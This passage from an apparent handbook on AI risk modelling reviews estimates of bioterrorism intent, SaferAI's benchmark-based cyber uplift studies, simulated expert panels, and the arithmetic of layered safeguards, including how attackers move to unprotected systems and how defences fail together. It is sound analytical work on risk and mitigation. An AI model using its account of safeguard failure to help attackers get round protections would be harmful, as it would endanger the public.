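He used these to choose 0.3 for PhDs, 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for others. For the first two groups, his 90% ranges run from a tenth of the central value to ten times it. For the third, the range is 0.003 to 0.3.

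The figure from past cases depends on who counts as a case. Two cases in 30 years among 20 million STEM graduates is a rate of 0.003 per million a year, not 0.01. In his appendix, Righetti gets 0.01 by counting 13 people in a database who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, and assuming that half of them had degrees. Most of these people were not trying to start an epidemic, but he expects unrecorded plots to make up for that.

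Righetti uses assassination plots as a reference class, a set of comparable events whose frequency the analyst can look up. He thinks that attempts to cause an epidemic are probably rarer, but that the records miss many of them, so he lets the two considerations cancel. The main text mistakenly gives the rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, while the appendix correctly gives one plot per 400 million. The appendix divides 32 plots since the Second World War by an average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years. The rate for the reference class is therefore about 0.0025 per million person-years, some 40 times lower than the figure in the main text.

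He also used rates of other violence to set upper limits on the intent weight. Airline pilots have deliberately crashed their planes at a rate of about 1 per 3 million pilot-years, and the United States has about 1 mass shooting per 12 million adults a year. He judges attempts to cause an epidemic to be more than ten times rarer than either, which would put the intent weight below about 0.03 per million by the pilot comparison and below about 0.008 by the mass-shooting comparison. The second limit is lower than the 0.03 he chose for STEM graduates, though he also worries that many attempts go unrecorded.

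Righetti's estimate from beliefs starts with a guess at how many Americans hold views whose extreme form might justify causing an epidemic. He then guessed how many hold the extreme form, how many of those act violently in a year, and how many would choose this kind of attack. The median result was one attempt per 2.1 billion people a year. He judged the size of the relevant groups partly from online communities, where he expects many members to be joking, and he left out people with no ideology. He is right to use such a long chain of guesses only as a lower bound.

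Nearly all the specialists he interviewed considered the motive exceptionally rare, though several thought an attempt plausible once in a generation. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than they want to kill as many people as possible. They usually prefer simple methods, and an infectious disease could kill their own supporters. But a person acting alone has fewer supporters to protect, and the novelty of the attack might appeal to someone who wants to shock. These arguments explain why the number is small but don't provide an estimate of it.

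For the survey, Williams and colleagues questioned 46 biosecurity specialists and 22 superforecasters (generalists selected for their record of accurate predictions). Their central estimates were 1 in 100,000 for PhDs and 1 in 10 million for STEM graduates. Two people answered 1 in 1,000. Righetti considers that answer absurd and suspects that some respondents misread the question.

His appendix then gives a best guess of 1 in 1 billion a year, or 0.001 per million, which is a thirtieth of the 0.03 per million his model uses for STEM graduates. The next table shows how much the choice matters, with every other parameter held at its baseline. The top row keeps the model's ratios between the groups, and the bottom row applies the survey's answer for STEM graduates to the third group.

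| Source of the intent weights | PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix's best guess | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.005% |
| Righetti's model | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.15% |
| Central survey answers | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.1% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 800. The survey's answers on intent are probably too high, because the same respondents put the overall risk at only about 0.3% a year, even including laboratory accidents. They may have been more doubtful than Righetti about the other steps, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

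With the arithmetic corrected, the recorded cases and the assassination plots both point to about 0.003 per million for STEM graduates, a tenth of the 0.03 that Righetti uses in the model. The higher figure is defensible if about nine in ten attempts go unrecorded. The ricin example suggests this is possible, but it rests on a few specialists' impressions of a much easier weapon.

The model also implies a number of attempts, which he does not report. If the intent weights apply to everyone in each group, multiplying A by R gives about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, including failures, with three quarters made by people without a STEM degree. By comparison, the database has 13 people who pursued any biological agent other than a toxin in about 30 years. An analyst who finds 2.6 a year too high should lower the weights, although lowering the third group's would hardly change the estimated number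 of successful attempts, because so few of its members could succeed.

### Intent that rises with AI capability

In Righetti's main scenario, an AI system raises the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11%, and also helps with planning. He raises L to 40% for PhDs and to 1% for others, and leaves O, E and D unchanged. He also doubles the intent weight from 0.03 to 0.06 for STEM graduates and from 0.01 to 0.02 for others, but keeps it at 0.3 for PhDs.

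He explains this in a footnote by saying that more people may be willing to try if they know that AI makes success much more likely. The reason is sound, and Brown and Cox criticize other models for leaving out this same response to opportunity. But he gives no evidence for a factor of two rather than 1.2 or 10.

Calculated by hand, the scenario gives 1.13% a year, against a published 1.05%. The effect of the doubling is large.

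| Intent weights in the AI scenario | Chance of an epidemic per year | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68% | 4.4 |
| Doubled for STEM graduates and others (Righetti) | 1.13% | 7.4 |
| As above, but STEM graduates raised to the PhDs' 0.3 | 3.9% | 25 |

The assumption about intent accounts for 46% of the increase in risk from 0.15% to about 1%. Attributing the whole increase to AI's effect on people's abilities would overstate that effect.

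The doubling also affects whether the scenario reaches the monetary threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework, which Righetti puts at $100 billion in his summary. He values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion. With intent held fixed, the extra deaths fall to roughly 6,500 and their value to $57 billion. That many deaths would still qualify as severe harm, because the framework also counts harm to thousands of people.

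Doubling could equally be too little. Righetti gives PhDs a higher intent weight partly because they are more likely to succeed. If that were the whole reason, STEM graduates with an 11% chance of success in the laboratory should have an intent weight closer to the PhDs' 0.3 than to 0.06, so the table includes that case. But PhDs may also think of such an attack more readily because of their work, and AI would not necessarily make anyone else more likely to think of one. An analyst who uses the model should report the result both with intent fixed and with intent raised, so that readers can see which part comes from ability.

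### What the reviewers changed

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts whose published views differed and advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task. The reviewers read a draft of his reasoning and gave a low and a high value for each parameter. After seeing the model's result for their values, they gave an overall estimate, which could differ from that result. They could then revise their answers after seeing the group's results. A public calculator lets readers enter their own values.

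| | Righetti | Six experts | All eleven reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| The same, AI scenario | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 5,000 (58 to 237,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| The same, AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

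The reviewers' figures are medians of their answers, with the median low and high values in brackets. The reviewers were close to Righetti on the baseline but expected AI to make less difference. They estimated that it would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, while he estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000. AI tripled the chance of an epidemic in their estimates and raised it sevenfold in his. They were more worried than he was about the worst cases, and their upper value for baseline deaths was nearly seven times his.

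The superforecasters gave higher estimates of intent than Righetti did for every group. Their range for STEM graduates was 0.01 to 1 per million, about three times his. They also thought fewer people outside the two educated groups had the means, and both sets of reviewers gave that group a lower chance of operational success. These differences partly offset one another, so agreement on the total is weak evidence for any single parameter.

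In their written comments, four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalized and two argued the opposite, a disagreement the medians do not show. Some reviewers' ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. Righetti's model gives PhDs ten times the intent weight of STEM graduates, and PhDs account for 76% of the baseline risk. Giving PhDs the STEM graduates' weight of 0.03 would cut the baseline from 0.15% to 0.05% a year.

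The reviewers had also all read Righetti's estimates before giving their own, so the review is less independent than it looks. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them, and he compares the review with the larger survey, whose respondents had not seen his numbers. The survey respondents' median for total risk rose from about 0.3% to about 2% a year in the most comparable scenario. That supports the general size of his result but not his intent weights, because the respondents gave much higher answers on intent.

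Anyone quoting the model should check whose estimates they are using. The web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% as the author's conclusion. In the full text, those figures are the reviewers' medians, and the author, Righetti, estimates a rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

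## Estimating how much AI raises the risk

Righetti's AI scenario assumes that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%. An analyst assessing a real system has to take a test score, such as "solves 55% of these security exercises", and estimate how much the system would help attackers. No formula converts the score into that estimate, so SaferAI asks experts to do it. Its published work on cyber attacks is detailed enough to follow step by step.

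### From a test score to a parameter

A key risk indicator is a measurement of an AI system that serves as evidence for a parameter in a risk model. An uplift study, such as the laboratory trial of novices (see "Checking estimates against results"), comes closest to what the analyst wants, but such studies are expensive and soon go out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore rely on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run cheaply on each new system. Their method has five steps:

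1. Choose a benchmark whose tasks resemble the step in the attack, and which the best systems are still far from completing.
2. Rank its tasks by difficulty.
3. Pick about five tasks, spread from easy to hard.
4. For each one, ask experts what value the parameter would have if this were the hardest task the AI system could do.
5. Interpolate between the answers to get a value for any level of ability.

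For their cyber study, Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Many of the others used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI system to mark the answers. Cybench has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank its tasks in four ways: scoring each task, estimating how long a person would need, repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picking the hardest. SaferAI then merged the four rankings with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. A cybersecurity expert independently ranked some of the tasks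 as a check.

For the question in step 4, experts assume that the system solves the named task more than nine times in ten, solves everything easier, and mostly fails at anything harder. They also assume that attackers have full use of it without safeguards, so their answers estimate the uplift before any mitigation. Criminals don't need to solve competition puzzles like the named task, so experts must also judge what else such a system could probably do.

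Suppose the baseline chance of completing a step is 0.25, and an expert gives the answers below for five Cybench tasks. The answers are invented, but the tasks' positions in a ranking of 42 are those of the tasks SaferAI gave its human panel.

| Position of the hardest task solved | Chance of success | Uplift factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| 11 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 34 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
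| 38 | 0.70 | 2.8 |

For a system whose hardest task is at position 20, a straight line between the second and third answers gives:

0.34 + (20 − 11) ÷ (24 − 11) × (0.45 − 0.34) = 0.42

That is an uplift factor of about 1.7 relative to a world without useful AI. But if attackers can already use a system at position 24, a developer deciding whether to release one at position 34 should compare 0.60 with 0.45, a ratio of only 1.3.

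The straight line assumes that usefulness to attackers rises evenly between the two tasks. SaferAI's experts instead expected a jump for the first step of a ransomware attack, getting into the victim's network. They thought AI would help very little until it could exploit a certain kind of flaw, then much more, and that further ability would add little. Interpolation is least reliable around such a jump, so an analyst who suspects one should ask about an extra task on each side of it.

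### Placing a real system on the scale

Real systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of in October 2025 came from OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, running the o3 model. It found five flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in a ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. To convert this into a single level, they added the positions, which gives 113, and looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than 113. The first 14 positions add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to do tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder.

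The agent had solved only two of the first 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones. The experts had estimated the effect of a system that never fails at easy tasks, but this agent often failed at them. It also had three attempts at each task, while the experts were asked to assume success more than nine times in ten. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect. It amounts to another judgement-based coefficient, and their risk distributions don't include its uncertainty.

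Rounding adds a further error. The human panel had answered for only five BountyBench tasks, and Murray and colleagues round down to the nearest one instead of interpolating. They chose a task that is at position 13 in their text but at position 16 in their table. If the table is right, they should have rounded down from 14 to the task at position 3, and the human panel's "state of the art" estimates are based on a level of ability one step too high for this benchmark.

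On Cybench the rounding went the other way. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 of the 37 tasks it attempted, which put it at position 20, but the nearest lower task that the human panel had considered was at position 11. SaferAI's simulated experts, discussed below, had answered questions about ten tasks, including one at position 19. "State of the art" therefore means a different level of ability for each panel, and neither level quite matches the test scores.

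### Nine experts and one scenario

The cyber study, published in December 2025, models nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent invoices to a state stealing weapons designs. Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. Using the IDEA protocol, they estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses and 50 ranges, explain them, and then revise them after an online workshop run by superforecasters.

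The experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 1, while quantities have no upper limit.

The workshop suggests another reason. Some experts argued that a lack of standing keeps people out of ransomware groups more than a lack of skill does, and noted that one group had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new members. Others expected newcomers to work alone, especially in countries with weak law enforcement, or expected some of the roughly 200 existing groups or individuals in the model to target smaller companies. On the number of attempts, the experts agreed that AI could take over slow technical work, but some doubted that criminals would want the attention that more attacks would bring. These disputes are about motives and opportunities, so they largely concern the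 intent weight, and a benchmark of technical skill cannot settle them.

The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the range's distance from the group's mean averaged only 0.38. This correlation does not measure accuracy either, because a well-informed expert who confidently disagreed with eight others would get a low value.

The panel's two odd answers, an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline and a flat line across all five levels, are not necessarily mistakes. An expert who thinks a step depends on something AI cannot provide should give the same estimate at every level.

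An uplift factor can also be wrong because its baseline is wrong. As described earlier, SaferAI tested its review of baselines by planting three false values. The review caught all three, but the details of the test make that result less impressive than it sounds.

| Step in the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
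| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a serious obstacle |

Murray and colleagues had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, and his first two objections were mild. The two errors were serious, however, because SaferAI does not ask experts about uplift for steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Either false value would have removed its step from the experts' questions, and the model would have assumed that AI made no difference at that step.

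### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of October 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline. They estimated still higher losses for a system able to do the hardest tasks the experts considered. The largest increase at the October 2025 level was for amateur phishing. Neither of the two benchmarks tests persuasive writing or other kinds of social engineering, so that estimate rests almost entirely on what the simulated experts already believed about AI and phishing.

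To find out which factors drove each increase, the study used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the things that contribute to it. An ordinary calculation in dollars depends on the order of the steps, since doubling the chance of success adds more dollars after the number of attackers has risen than before. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and removes the problem. If u₁ to uₙ are the uplift factors, then:

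Share of factor i = ln(uᵢ) ÷ (|ln(u₁)| + … + |ln(uₙ)|)

Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts per attacker by 1.2, the chance of success by 2 and the damage per attack by 1.25. The risk rises by a factor of 4.5, and the four factors' shares of that increase, on a log scale, are 27%, 12%, 46% and 15%. A factor that AI reduces gets a negative share.

The factor that contributed most to the increase in risk varied across the study's scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. A model that applies uplift only to the chance of success, as many simple ones do, would therefore miss much of the increase. In the example, such a model would show the risk doubling when the risk had risen by a factor of 4.5.

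In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the October 2025 systems appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that an unreliable assistant could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The baselines had wide, lopsided ranges, but the simulated experts often gave narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean even when the best guess goes up.

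Suppose the baseline for the number of attacks has a best guess of 100 and limits of 10 and 400. With the PERT distribution, its mean is (10 + 4 × 100 + 400) ÷ 6, or 135. If the estimate with AI has a best guess of 110 and limits of 80 and 140, its mean is 110. The best guess has risen by 10%, but the uplift factor, calculated as the ratio of the means, is 0.81. Analysts can quickly detect this problem by comparing the ratio of best guesses with the ratio of means. If one is above 1 and the other is below 1, they should ask whether the expert meant the estimate with AI to rule out the extreme values that the baseline allows.

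Uplift factors also fail for attacks that nobody attempts yet. If amateurs never attack a well-protected industrial site today, the baseline is zero and the ratio is undefined, even if AI might enable many of them to try. The analyst has to ask for the number of attempts directly, without a historical rate to start from.

### Simulated experts

Human experts' time limits how many scenarios SaferAI can model, so it used a language model instead for the other eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented specialists, including a "red team operator", who tests companies' defences by attacking them. Each analysed the benchmark task, then gave an estimate, a range and reasons. SaferAI used only one round of estimates because further rounds made little difference. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

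In the ransomware scenario, which a human panel also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If two quantities are each estimated 70% lower and everything else is equal, the product is 9% of the human figure. In the full model, the increase in risk calculated from the human panel's estimates was in places more than ten times that calculated from the simulated panel's.

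The simulated estimates were also sometimes lower for harder tasks. This should not have happened, because the instructions stated that the hypothetical AI system could do every easier task as well. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates may reflect how relevant each task was to the attack, or that the language model's ranking of difficulty may have been more accurate than their own. The humans were more consistent, perhaps because they saw all the tasks at once and could put their answers in order.

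The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the low estimates. The prompt for probabilities, which Murray and colleagues published, includes warnings that the model has been overconfident in the past and that AI errors make an attack more likely to fail. It includes no reasons why AI might help more than expected. The simulated experts still matched the humans on probabilities, so the wording cannot have had a large effect there, but rerunning the questions about quantities with neutral wording would show whether it affected those estimates.

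Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, and call the use of simulated experts experimental. They think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. But the problem with narrow ranges lowered the results in some scenarios more than in others, which could change how the scenarios rank.

### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) is the most detailed test of simulated panels so far, and compares them with measured results as well as with human opinion. It uses language models for the whole Delphi procedure. Five simulated experts give estimates and reasons, a simulated mediator summarises them anonymously, and the experts revise their answers. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber study, so the paper is not an entirely independent check on that study.

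Nobody knows the true uplift from AI, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on benchmark scores, which can be measured. They hid one AI system's score, showed the panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. They did this for every system on Cybench and on CyberGym, a benchmark based on 1,507 known software flaws. On BountyBench, they hid one score at a time in a table of ten systems and three types of task: finding, exploiting and repairing flaws.

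| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores, GPT-5.1 | Correlation with true scores, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error, percentage points | Average error from guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 | 16.7 |

Two of the three open-weight models tested, which anyone can download, did about as well. The third, Llama 4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench.

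The panels were using what they knew about the systems. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. A panel that knows nothing and guesses near the average would be expected to produce a negative correlation, because hiding a strong system's score lowers the average of the rest. Most of the improvement came from restoring the systems' names, and describing the benchmark added little.

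The BountyBench correlation overstates the panels' accuracy because some of the three types of task are much easier than others. Guessing the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation was 0.71. The panels' ranges also reflected their uncertainty poorly. Depending on the benchmark, between 39% and 80% of the ranges contained the true score.

These results show that a language model can predict an AI system's score on a security test when given the system's name and its rivals' scores. The uplift question is how many more companies will fall victim to ransomware given that score, and the answer depends on attackers, defenders and the police. Like good answers to seed questions from a neighbouring subject, the results are weak evidence for trusting a language model, though poor results would be a reason to reject it.

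### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. One was an earlier SaferAI pilot, in which two human groups estimated the chance that criminals would succeed in developing malware with AI systems of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by 5.0 percentage points on average. But the two groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points away from the second. The correct answer isn't known, so we can't tell which group GPT-5.1 should match.

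Another was SaferAI's ransomware panel. The simulated panels again came close to the humans on probabilities and diverged on the number of attackers and attempts. SaferAI's simulated experts had tended to give figures that were too low, but here Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher figures than the humans for the more capable AI systems, and GPT-5.1 stayed fairly close to the humans. The error seems to depend on the language model and the prompt, so an analyst cannot correct for it by multiplying every simulated quantity by a fixed number.

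The third study was about sea level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, both language models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the simulated panels' estimates were closest to the humans' when there was a known baseline nearby, and furthest from them when the panels had to extrapolate. Estimates for AI systems more capable than any that exist are also extrapolations.

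One disagreement came from how the question was worded. Both simulated panels had put the ransom payment with AI below the baseline without it. According to their briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel had multiplied these figures and started from $165,000 per successful attack, but the risk model uses the amount paid by those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level, and Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human figure at the highest level.

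One of SaferAI's nine human experts may have made the same mistake. That expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, and multiplying the baseline by 30% gives slightly less than that. This is only a guess, because Murray and colleagues do not say which factor the estimate concerned.

The correction also shows a weakness in using agreement as the test. Lorenz and Fritz looked for an ambiguity because the panels disagreed. If a badly worded question had led both panels to the same wrong answer, nobody would have had a reason to look. Language models learn from the same security reports that human experts read, so the two are likely to share some mistakes. Murray and colleagues accept that comparing two sets of estimates cannot rule out that both are wrong.

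Five simulated experts also do not provide five independent opinions. In the ransomware study, the estimates of simulated experts running on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. When the same simulated expert was run on different models, its estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards. Invented biographies therefore add little variety, and a narrow final spread mostly reflects the use of a single model. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between models.

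The strongest argument for simulated panels is that an analyst can run them again. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 ice-sheet observations made after the original study, its medians fell by between 11% and 28%. The new figures aren't necessarily better, but reconvening human experts for a similar update would have taken months. For now, analysts could sensibly put the questions to two or three language models before the human panel meets, to find questions that the models misread and to fill in probabilities that have little effect on the total. People should still estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, because simulated panels have been least consistent on those estimates.

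### When systems outgrow the benchmark

The "state of the art" in SaferAI's results dates from October 2025 and was already a little out of date then, because the BountyBench leaderboard had no results for the newest models. Scores were rising quickly. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those it attempted. Anyone using the study a year later would need to look up current scores for both benchmarks and find the matching level in the study. The results for the most capable hypothetical system may well be a better guide to present risk than those labelled "state of the art".

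A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer distinguish them. The risk model's indicator then stops moving, though the risk may keep rising. The experts' highest estimate was for a system that could do the hardest task on their list but would mostly fail at anything harder. A system that solves the entire benchmark could be slightly or vastly more capable than that. If uplift rises with ability, the highest estimate is a minimum for such a system, and the analyst should report it as one.

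Replacing the benchmark means asking the experts every question again, and each expert gives 50 sets of answers for a single scenario. Preparing for saturation in the first study takes less work. The organiser can add a sixth question, about a system that does every task in the benchmark and much harder ones. Testing the same systems on an older and a newer benchmark, while both still distinguish between the systems, would also show which level on one corresponds to which level on the other. Murray and colleagues plan to combine several benchmarks into one underlying measure of ability, so that the estimates no longer depend on a single set of tasks.

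## Estimating how well safeguards work

SaferAI's experts estimate uplift for an AI system without safeguards, and Righetti's AI scenario also excludes new safeguards. An analyst who applies either set of estimates to a protected system therefore has to choose a value for mitigation effectiveness. The safeguard's test result is not enough to set this value, because it doesn't account for attempts that never reach the safeguard or people who seek help elsewhere.

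### Efficacy, coverage and displacement

A safeguard's coverage is the share of all attempts it applies to, and its efficacy is the share of those attempts it stops. A safeguard with 60% coverage and 90% efficacy stops 54% of all attempts (0.6 × 0.9). With the same coverage, a safeguard with 100% efficacy would still stop only 60%.

Displacement happens when people whom the safeguard stops try another route. If e is efficacy, c is coverage, d is the share of stopped attempts that move, and r is the chance of success on the new route divided by the chance on the old one, then:

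m = e × c × (1 − d × r)

| What happens to the stopped attempts | Mitigation effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries another route | 54% |
| Half move to a route that works half as well | 41% |
| Half move to a route that works equally well | 27% |
| All move to a route that works equally well | 0% |

Some people will avoid the safeguard from the start. If a third of the attempts it would have covered go straight to an unprotected system, coverage falls from 60% to 40% and effectiveness to 36%. The analyst should count those people in either c or d, not both.

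The ransomware question in "Defining a coefficient so that experts can estimate it" told experts to assume that no similar AI system was available, so their answers leave out attackers who would switch to another one. Such an answer is useful for comparing two safeguards on the same system, but it is too high for forecasting how many companies will be harmed. A developer and a regulator may also need different values, because an attacker who moves to a competitor's system no longer adds to the risk from the first developer's product, but the regulator still has to count the attack.

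Coverage can mislead when attempts differ in how much harm they would do. Suppose a safeguard covers 60% of attempts and stops 90% of those it covers, but the covered attempts all come from beginners, who would cause only 10% of the harm. The safeguard stops 54% of attempts but prevents only 9% of the harm. If the model uses one average figure for harm per success, the analyst should either estimate coverage as a share of harm or model the two groups separately.

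### Layers that fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that no single technique is dependable enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual calculation, which is to multiply the layers' failure rates. If two layers each stop 80% of attempts, each misses 20%, and together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. This is correct only if the layers fail independently.

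Reliability engineers' simplest formula for common-cause failures, the beta-factor model, splits each layer's failures into a shared fraction s, due to a cause that defeats every layer, and an independent remainder. (Engineers usually write s as β.) If each of two layers fails with probability q, then:

Chance that both fail = s × q + [(1 − s) × q]²

With q at 0.2 and half of each layer's failures due to a shared cause, this gives 0.1 + 0.1², or about 11%. The next table adds an equally good third layer with the same shared cause.

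| Shared fraction of failures | Two layers miss | Three layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

When the shared fraction is one half, the third layer hardly helps. Shared causes also increase the combined failure rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. If each of two layers misses 1% of attempts, a shared fraction of 0.1 raises the combined failure rate elevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.11%.

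The shared fraction is usually a judgement as well. Engineers with good maintenance records can count the failures that also disabled the backup. When records are sparse, they score the system on a checklist, such as the one in the functional safety standard IEC 61508, which covers how far apart the components are and how much their designs differ. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the engineering tradition behind such standards assumes people can identify most failure modes in advance, and that this assumption fits AI poorly.

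A panel will find it hard to answer "What fraction of failures share a cause?" It is more concrete to ask "Out of every 100 attempts that get past the first layer, how many would also get past the second?" If each layer misses 20% of attempts on its own, an answer of 20 means the layers are independent, and an answer of 55 corresponds to half of failures sharing a cause. The analyst can then multiply 0.20 by 0.55 to estimate, without the formula, that 11% of attempts get past both layers. The panel should also list what the layers have in common, such as training data, an underlying AI model, or a team that decided what to look for.

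The evidence so far suggests that analysts should not assume failures are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written separately failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining five programs written by AI models by majority vote gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed.

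*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven safeguard layers on one AI model. Every measurable pair of layers tended to fail together, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. At those correlations, two layers that each miss 20% of attempts would both miss between 9% and 16% of them. The corresponding shared fractions are about 0.36 and 0.79.

Most of that correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attempts of similar difficulty. Layers can therefore fail together just because some attempts are harder to stop. Suppose half of all attempts come from beginners and half from skilled attackers, and each of two layers misses 5% of the beginners' attempts and 35% of the skilled attackers'. Each layer misses 20% of attempts on average, and multiplying those averages suggests that both layers miss 4%. But even if the layers fail independently within each group,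 both miss 6.3%. Estimating the groups separately removes this error, but any shared cause of failure within a group still needs its own estimate.

Safeguards outside the AI system probably share fewer causes of failure with those inside it than the internal ones share with each other. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of controls on the materials needed for an attack. A flaw in a chatbot's filter doesn't disable a supplier's checks, although a skilled attacker may be harder for both to stop.

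### What 68 forecasters expected

The 2025 survey that Righetti used for his upper bounds on intent also covered safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change under various conditions.

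| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

AI systems had met the condition about the troubleshooting test within months of the survey (see "Checking estimates against results"). Under the package of safeguards, developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against attempts to get round their refusals. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

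The medians imply two different values for the package's effectiveness. It reduces the total risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a 68% reduction, and removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or 89%. The first figure applies to the total risk and the second only to the risk added by AI. In Righetti's AI scenario, reducing his published total of 1.05% a year by 68% gives 0.34%, while reducing only the increase above his 0.15% baseline by 89% gives a total of 0.24%. Either calculation may count some protection twice, because Righetti's model already includes obstacles such as the existing screening of DNA orders.

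The 89% also includes the effect of screening DNA orders, not just that of the AI safeguards. Screening would hinder people who never use AI, so it should reduce the baseline too. If it cut the baseline from 0.3% to 0.15%, AI would account for 0.25 percentage points of the remaining 0.4%, and the package would have removed 74% of the added risk instead of 89%.

A third value, a 73% reduction, is a mistake. A reader could easily compute it from the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* on GovAI's website, because the abstract gives the 1.5% and then the 0.4%. But the experts gave the 0.4% for the scenario in which AI helps half of non-experts, where the figure without safeguards is 1.25%, not 1.5%.

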